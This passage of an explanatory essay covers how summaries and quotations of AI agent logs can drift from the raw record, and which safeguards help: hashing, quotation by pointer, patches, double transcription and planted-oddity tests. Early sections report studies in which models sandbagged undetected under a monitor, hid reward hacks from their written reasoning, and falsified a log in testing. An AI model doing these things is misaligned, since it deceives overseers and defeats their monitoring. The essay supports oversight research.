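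*The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* (2026) compares a model's hidden reasoning with the reasoning it writes in its visible output when asked. In six models, the two kinds of reasoning differed in recurring ways, including how much the model talked to itself, backtracked and checked its work. For some models, one or two such features were enough to tell the two kinds apart with over 90% accuracy.

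The differences mattered for monitoring. In one experiment, models that knew about a monitor had the opportunity to underperform on purpose. Claude Sonnet 4 did so undetected in 47% of cases when it reasoned visibly, but in only 8% when it used its hidden reasoning. An overseer should therefore not treat visible reasoning as a stand-in for hidden reasoning. But the model writes each text separately, so comparing them can't show whether anybody replaced an odd word. Measuring that would require comparing the raw reasoning with a summary of it.

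### Warning signs that were never written

A monitor that understood every odd word would still miss whatever the model left out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for an example involving reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a shortcut without really doing the task. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The figures describe a small training run, unrelated to any released model, in which the training process could see the model's reasoning and penalise the model for what it wrote there.

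During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

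OpenAI has a related puzzle in a test of whether o3 will falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of reinforcement learning and release, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of samples, and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

Google's figures allow a rough comparison with normalisation. Let u be the share of hacks that the model never mentions, and m the share of the mentioned ones that a summary or monitor misses because of odd wording. If everything else goes well:

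share of hacks missed = u + (1 − u) × m

With u at 36.4%, odd wording would have to hide 57% of the mentioned hacks to hide as many hacks as silence does. That seems very unlikely, since models usually describe their shortcuts in plain words. With u at 11.2%, as at the start of the run, it would only have to hide 13%. This seems more plausible for a model with a vocabulary like o3's.

The two problems may also be hard to separate. If researchers search a model's reasoning for familiar hacking terms, they will count a hack as unmentioned when the model described it in unfamiliar ones. Some hacks counted as unmentioned could therefore have been described in odd wording that the search missed, and only someone who read the raw reasoning could find out.

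## Which safeguards keep a record faithful?

The most reliable safeguards leave the copying to ordinary software. If a program keeps the raw log and inserts the quotations, a model can't change "biling-db-2" inside them. But the model still chooses which passages to quote and writes the sentences around them, so a report can mislead even if every quotation is exact. Instructions alone are less effective. When Lee and colleagues told two models not to correct anything, most of the errors on altered pages remained.

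### Older ways of protecting odd wording

The Masoretes, Jewish scribes and scholars of about the seventh to tenth centuries, had to preserve a sacred text that contained apparent mistakes. Where the written form differed from the form traditionally read aloud, they kept the written letters in the text and put the spoken form in the margin. In Ezekiel 48:16, for example, the word "five" appears twice in a row in a measurement, which looks like a copying slip. The Masoretes kept both words and noted that the reader should say only one. Scholars disagree about whether such notes began as corrections or as variants from other manuscripts, but either way later readers can see both forms.

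They also counted words and letters. The five books of the Torah have 304,805 letters in the current version, so a copy with a different total must differ from it somewhere. A count can't show where, and it misses any change that keeps the total the same. A letter count would detect "biling" changed to "billing", which adds a letter, but not "hushed" changed to "pushed".

Editors have added other conventions, and each has a counterpart for AI records:

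| Practice | Purpose | Modern counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | To show that a copy has changed | A cryptographic hash |
| Written form in the text, expected form in the margin | To help the reader without losing the original | Separate fields for the logged name and a suggested correction |
| "Sic" (Latin for "thus") after an odd word | To show that the oddity comes from the source | A flag such as "spelled this way in the log" |
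| An edition that reproduces every error, beside one that normalises openly | To serve both investigators and ordinary readers | A raw log linked to a readable report |
| Two independent transcriptions, compared | To expose one copyist's slips | Two transcription systems, compared by software |

A copyist can mark odd wording with "sic" only after noticing it. Models rarely mention odd wording unless someone asks, so when a model flags nothing, an overseer can't assume the log contained nothing strange.

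### Keeping and sealing the raw record

The simplest technical measure is to keep the raw log beside every summary. Software records each event as it happens, numbers the lines and stores them where the agent can't edit them. Each statement in the summary links to the log lines that support it. An investigator can then look up the server's actual name, but nothing prompts them to check.

A cryptographic hash reveals later changes to the stored log. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same code. Software computes the code when it writes the log, stores the code somewhere else, and later recomputes it from the log to check that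 the two codes match.

To protect the order of the entries as well, software can link the codes in a chain:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of text, and hᵢ is the code after entry i. If somebody alters, removes or reorders an early entry, every later code changes. A person or agent who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the chain, so the organisation has to keep some of the codes where that person or agent can't change them.

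Unlike the Masoretes' count, a hash detects the change from "hushed" to "pushed". But it shows only that a text has not changed since hashing. If an agent had already written "billing-db-2" in its progress notes by mistake, the hash won't detect the error. Nor can a hash check a summary against its log, because the two are meant to differ.

### Quotations that the model never types

In quotation by pointer, the model selects a passage and software copies it. The software first numbers the lines or sentences of the source. The model then writes only a reference, such as "lines 212–214", in place of each quotation, and the software replaces the reference with the original text.

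Willison, a software blogger, credits Matt Yeung with describing this pattern under the name "deterministic quoting" and considers it tricky to build from scratch. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a commercial version for Claude that guarantees every pointer leads to a real place in the supplied documents. This version uses slightly more input, but Anthropic doesn't count the quoted text as output.

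A valid pointer can still select the wrong lines. In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) studied a related editing method in which the model lists the ranges of lines to keep and types only the new text. With ideal pointers, software rebuilt all 482 test documents exactly. When Liu randomly shifted the start and end of each range by up to one line, only 15.48% of the documents were correct. In a report, a similar error might show the engineer a genuine log line about a different connection. Displaying the line's time and the neighbouring lines would make the error easier to spot.

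Another safeguard restricts what the model can type. While the model is writing a quotation, the method in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) blocks every token that would not continue a passage found in the source. This guarantees that the quoted words occur somewhere in the source. But if "connected to billing-db-2" appears elsewhere in the log, the model can still write that common name when the line it is quoting has an odd one. The restriction should therefore apply to a particular line rather than to the whole log.

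CopyGen, an add-on by Zhang and colleagues, is less strict. It proposes a long stretch of the source and accepts as much of it as the model's adjusted scores support. Across three small models and four kinds of material, it raised the average share of perfect copies from 51.9% to 70.3%. It also produced output about 15 times as fast, because it can accept many tokens at once. But it needs access to a model's internal scores, which most commercial providers don't offer in full.

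Models often choose the wrong passage even when they must quote exactly. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) restricted quotations to the wording of the source and scored Qwen3-8B by F1. On biomedical questions, it scored 43.37 for citing the right documents but only 17.35 for quoting the right passages. On the same questions, 81.8% of citations went to the first two of five documents. A model that treated a log in the same way would neglect the later entries.

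Omission is just as hard to prevent. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers using only quoted passages. The best passage-selection model found 45% of the words that human annotators had marked as relevant, and 65% of the words it selected were relevant. The test had only 20 queries, and the researchers acknowledge that relevance is partly subjective. They call the system "hallucination-free" in the title, which is fair for the wording but doesn't mean the answers are complete.

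### Checking quotations that the model typed

If the model types its own quotations, software can look up each one in the source and flag any that don't match. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VetScore*, did this for six models that answered veterinary questions, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro sort the mismatches. Five of the six models are shown here:

| Model | Exact match on the cited lines | Only formatting, ellipses or a wrong line number | Paraphrase | Partly or wholly fabricated |
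|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 16.3% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 19.6% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 20.6% | 23.4% | 14.5% |

A strict check would have produced many false alarms. For GPT-5.4, about four-fifths of the mismatches were minor, and most of those came from ellipses. Paraphrases matter more here because they put new wording inside a quotation without marking it. The exact split is uncertain because Gemini sorted the mismatches, and it agreed with a human on 89 of 100 cases.

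Loosening the check too far would hide real changes. A search that ignores capitalisation would accept "Ipv" for "IPv", the error that Zhang's team found in a copied key. For logs, it seems safer to ignore differences in spacing and line breaks but not in letters, digits or punctuation.

A quotation that matches its source may not support the claim beside it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about clinical guidelines and told them to back every claim with a quotation. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched the source, allowing for small formatting differences. But a language-model judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims and partly supported most of the others. When the researchers searched the same sections for better quotations, that share rose to 85.1%. Most of the claims were therefore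 probably sound, but a reader couldn't have confirmed many of them from the quotations provided.

A quotation can also stop too soon. In one CopyGen example, a model that was supposed to copy a laboratory procedure stopped before the sentence about the control cells. Every word it copied was correct, so string matching would not have detected the omission.

Asking a model to do the matching adds a new source of error. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) altered legal citations so that they pointed to the wrong page of the right case. GPT-5 sometimes claimed to have verified wording that was not on the page. In 92% of the cases where it wrongly accepted an altered citation with a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page, so a simple text search would have caught the error.

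When a quotation doesn't match, software can replace it with the most similar passage in the source. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) uses this repair, and Yeginbergen and colleagues tested a version that measures the overlap in words:

similarity = number of shared words / number of different words in both passages together

Suppose the model writes "agent connected to billing-db-2 over port 5432 at 02:14". The true line is identical except that it has "biling-db-2", and another line is identical except that it has the time 02:11. Each line shares eight words with the quotation, out of ten distinct words across the two, so both lines score 0.8 and the software has no basis for choosing. The software should show in the report that the original quotation failed to match, instead of repairing it silently.

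### Small patches instead of whole files

When a model has to edit a record, it can write a patch that lists what to remove and insert. Software applies the patch and leaves every other line unchanged. Liu compared four formats on 97 edits to prose and code. A program derived the ideal edit in each case, so any failure came from the format rather than from a model.

| Format | Total tokens | Failed edits |
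|---|---:|---:|
| Rewriting the whole file | 26,729 | 0 |
| Searching for a passage and replacing it | 4,640 | 11 |
| Unified diff (changes listed by line number, with headers) | 6,639 | 0 |
| Line ranges to keep, plus new text | 4,401 | 0 |

The three shorter formats used between a sixth and a quarter of the tokens. Rewriting the whole file has no failures in the table only because the test assumed perfect copying. All 11 failures of search-and-replace occurred because the passage appeared more than once and the software changed the first occurrence, which could easily happen in a repetitive log. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) notes that search-and-replace can also fail if the file contains the same characters that mark the boundaries of the patch.

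A model can still normalise wording inside a patch, but a reviewer would see, for example, that the patch removes "biling-db-2" and inserts "billing-db-2". Patches protect a record only if the model uses them, and the models that Laban and colleagues gave editing tools often rewrote whole files instead. Software could compare each new version with the old one and reject any change outside the lines the model was asked to edit.

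### A second transcription

A scan or recording contains no typed characters for software to copy, so a person or program has to transcribe it. Clinical researchers often have paper forms typed up twice and compare the results. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, a review of published studies, found 4 to 650 errors per 10,000 fields with single entry and 4 to 33 with double entry.

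A small error rate per field can still affect many records. *Open access tools for quality-assured and efficient data entry* reports that, in a tobacco survey in India, double entry exposed errors in an average of 0.7% of the fields about individuals. Because each record had many fields, 24% of the records contained an error.

Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry*, describe double entry as the gold standard but laborious. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* found that in four trials of a drug against intestinal worms, double entry reduced errors but had a limited effect on the results. A few wrong digits may barely change an average over many patients, but they could matter more to an overseer looking for a single event.

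The comparison misses an error only if both transcribers write the same wrong thing. Suppose that each gets a word wrong with probability p, that their errors are independent, and that there are k equally likely wrong versions. Then:

P(both make the same error) = p² / k

With p = 1% and k = 10, this is one word in 100,000. But normalisation violates both assumptions, because two language models are likely to change the same words to the same expected form. If two copies of one model always normalise the same 1% of names, the second copy catches none of those changes.

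The second transcriber should therefore have a weak language prior. The traditional OCR programs that Lee and colleagues tested restored none of the scrambled words, so one of these programs and a vision-language model should disagree on many of the words that the model normalises. A person can settle each disagreement by looking at the page. Tesseract and Gemini-3-Flash would disagree on about five words at most on an unaltered English page of 600 words, but Tesseract alone would make roughly 180 errors on a typical Korean page, which is far too many to check.

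A weak prior matters, but so does the choice of transcription program. In the test of finding product codes, the F1 score was 86.4% when Tesseract transcribed the pages for Claude, 96.1% with docTR and 99.1% with MinerU2.5-Pro, a small vision-language model specialised in documents. Comparing two systems' readings can't help where damage to the page leads both to the same misreading.

### Planting oddities to test the whole route

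Each of these measures protects part of the route from an event to an overseer. An organisation can test the whole route by planting known oddities in logs and counting how many arrive unchanged:

1. Copy some real logs and plant 300 oddities in them, such as look-alike server names, unusual verbs and surprising quantities. Keep a list of what they are and where.
2. List 300 ordinary names, verbs and quantities from the same logs for comparison.
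3. Send the logs through the same models, prompts and rewriting steps as real ones, including the final report for a human reader.
4. Compare the report with both lists, and class each item as unchanged, openly corrected, silently altered or missing.

The ordinary items show whether odd wording is recorded less faithfully. The test reports should stay out of the normal queue so that nobody acts on a false alarm.

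Suppose that none of the 300 oddities is altered. If the true alteration rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

Even if all 300 oddities arrive unaltered, the true alteration rate could be as high as about 1%. If real logs contain 10,000 similar passages, up to about 100 could be altered. One alteration among the 300 raises the upper bound to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. To lower it to 0.1%, about 3,000 oddities would have to arrive unaltered.

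A summary leaves out most of a log, which weakens the result. If only 60 of the 300 oddities appear in the reports, all unchanged, the upper bound on the alteration rate is 4.9%. The organisation would also have to decide whether the reports should have included the other 240.

The bound applies only to passages like the planted ones. At the rates measured on single highlighted words, Qwen3-VL-4B would probably have scored perfectly on a test with 300 random strings, but would have restored about 15 of 300 scrambled words. The planted items should therefore come from past incidents and real logs, or match them in length, closeness to a common word and how repetitive the surrounding text is.

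The planted oddities also need to vary, because planting "biling-db-2" 300 times tests the handling of only one name. A new model or prompt can change the result, so the organisation should repeat the test with fresh oddities after each change.

### Long logs, private data and readable reports

Raw logs are worth keeping even if they are too long for people to read in full, because an overseer can read the report and open only the lines behind its most important statements. To guard against omissions, ordinary software can attach to the report a list of every server name, account and outside address that is new to the logs. The engineer would then see "Biling-db-2" even if the model left it out. The list would miss a familiar name in an unusual role, and could become long on a busy network.

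Random checks help too, but they need a large sample. If 1% of a report's statements contain an altered detail, someone who compares 50 randomly chosen statements with the log has about a 40% chance of finding at least one alteration. If they compare 300, the chance is about 95%.

Raw logs may also contain private data. An organisation can restrict access, delete old logs on a schedule and replace private details with codes before most people see the log. Conventional software should assign the codes and give every distinct string its own, so that "biling-db-2" becomes HOST-17 and "billing-db-2" becomes HOST-04. A language model might assume that the two names belong to one machine and give them the same code, which would remove the only clue that they differ. Separate codes still hide how similar the names are, so an authorised investigator needs the key that links codes to names.

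Keeping only the hashes would not solve the privacy problem. A hash can confirm that a log is the original, but it can't restore a deleted log. Hashes of short details such as telephone numbers also aren't anonymous, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match.

The last objection, that normalisation helps readers, is often right, and the Masoretes' layout shows how to keep that benefit. A report could print "biling-db-2 (perhaps billing-db-2)", with software copying the name from the log and the model suggesting the correction. Marking every corrected typo would clutter the page, and readers might start to ignore the marks. A sensible compromise is to show both forms for names, numbers and quotations, and to show minor corrections to ordinary prose only in a version the reader can switch on.
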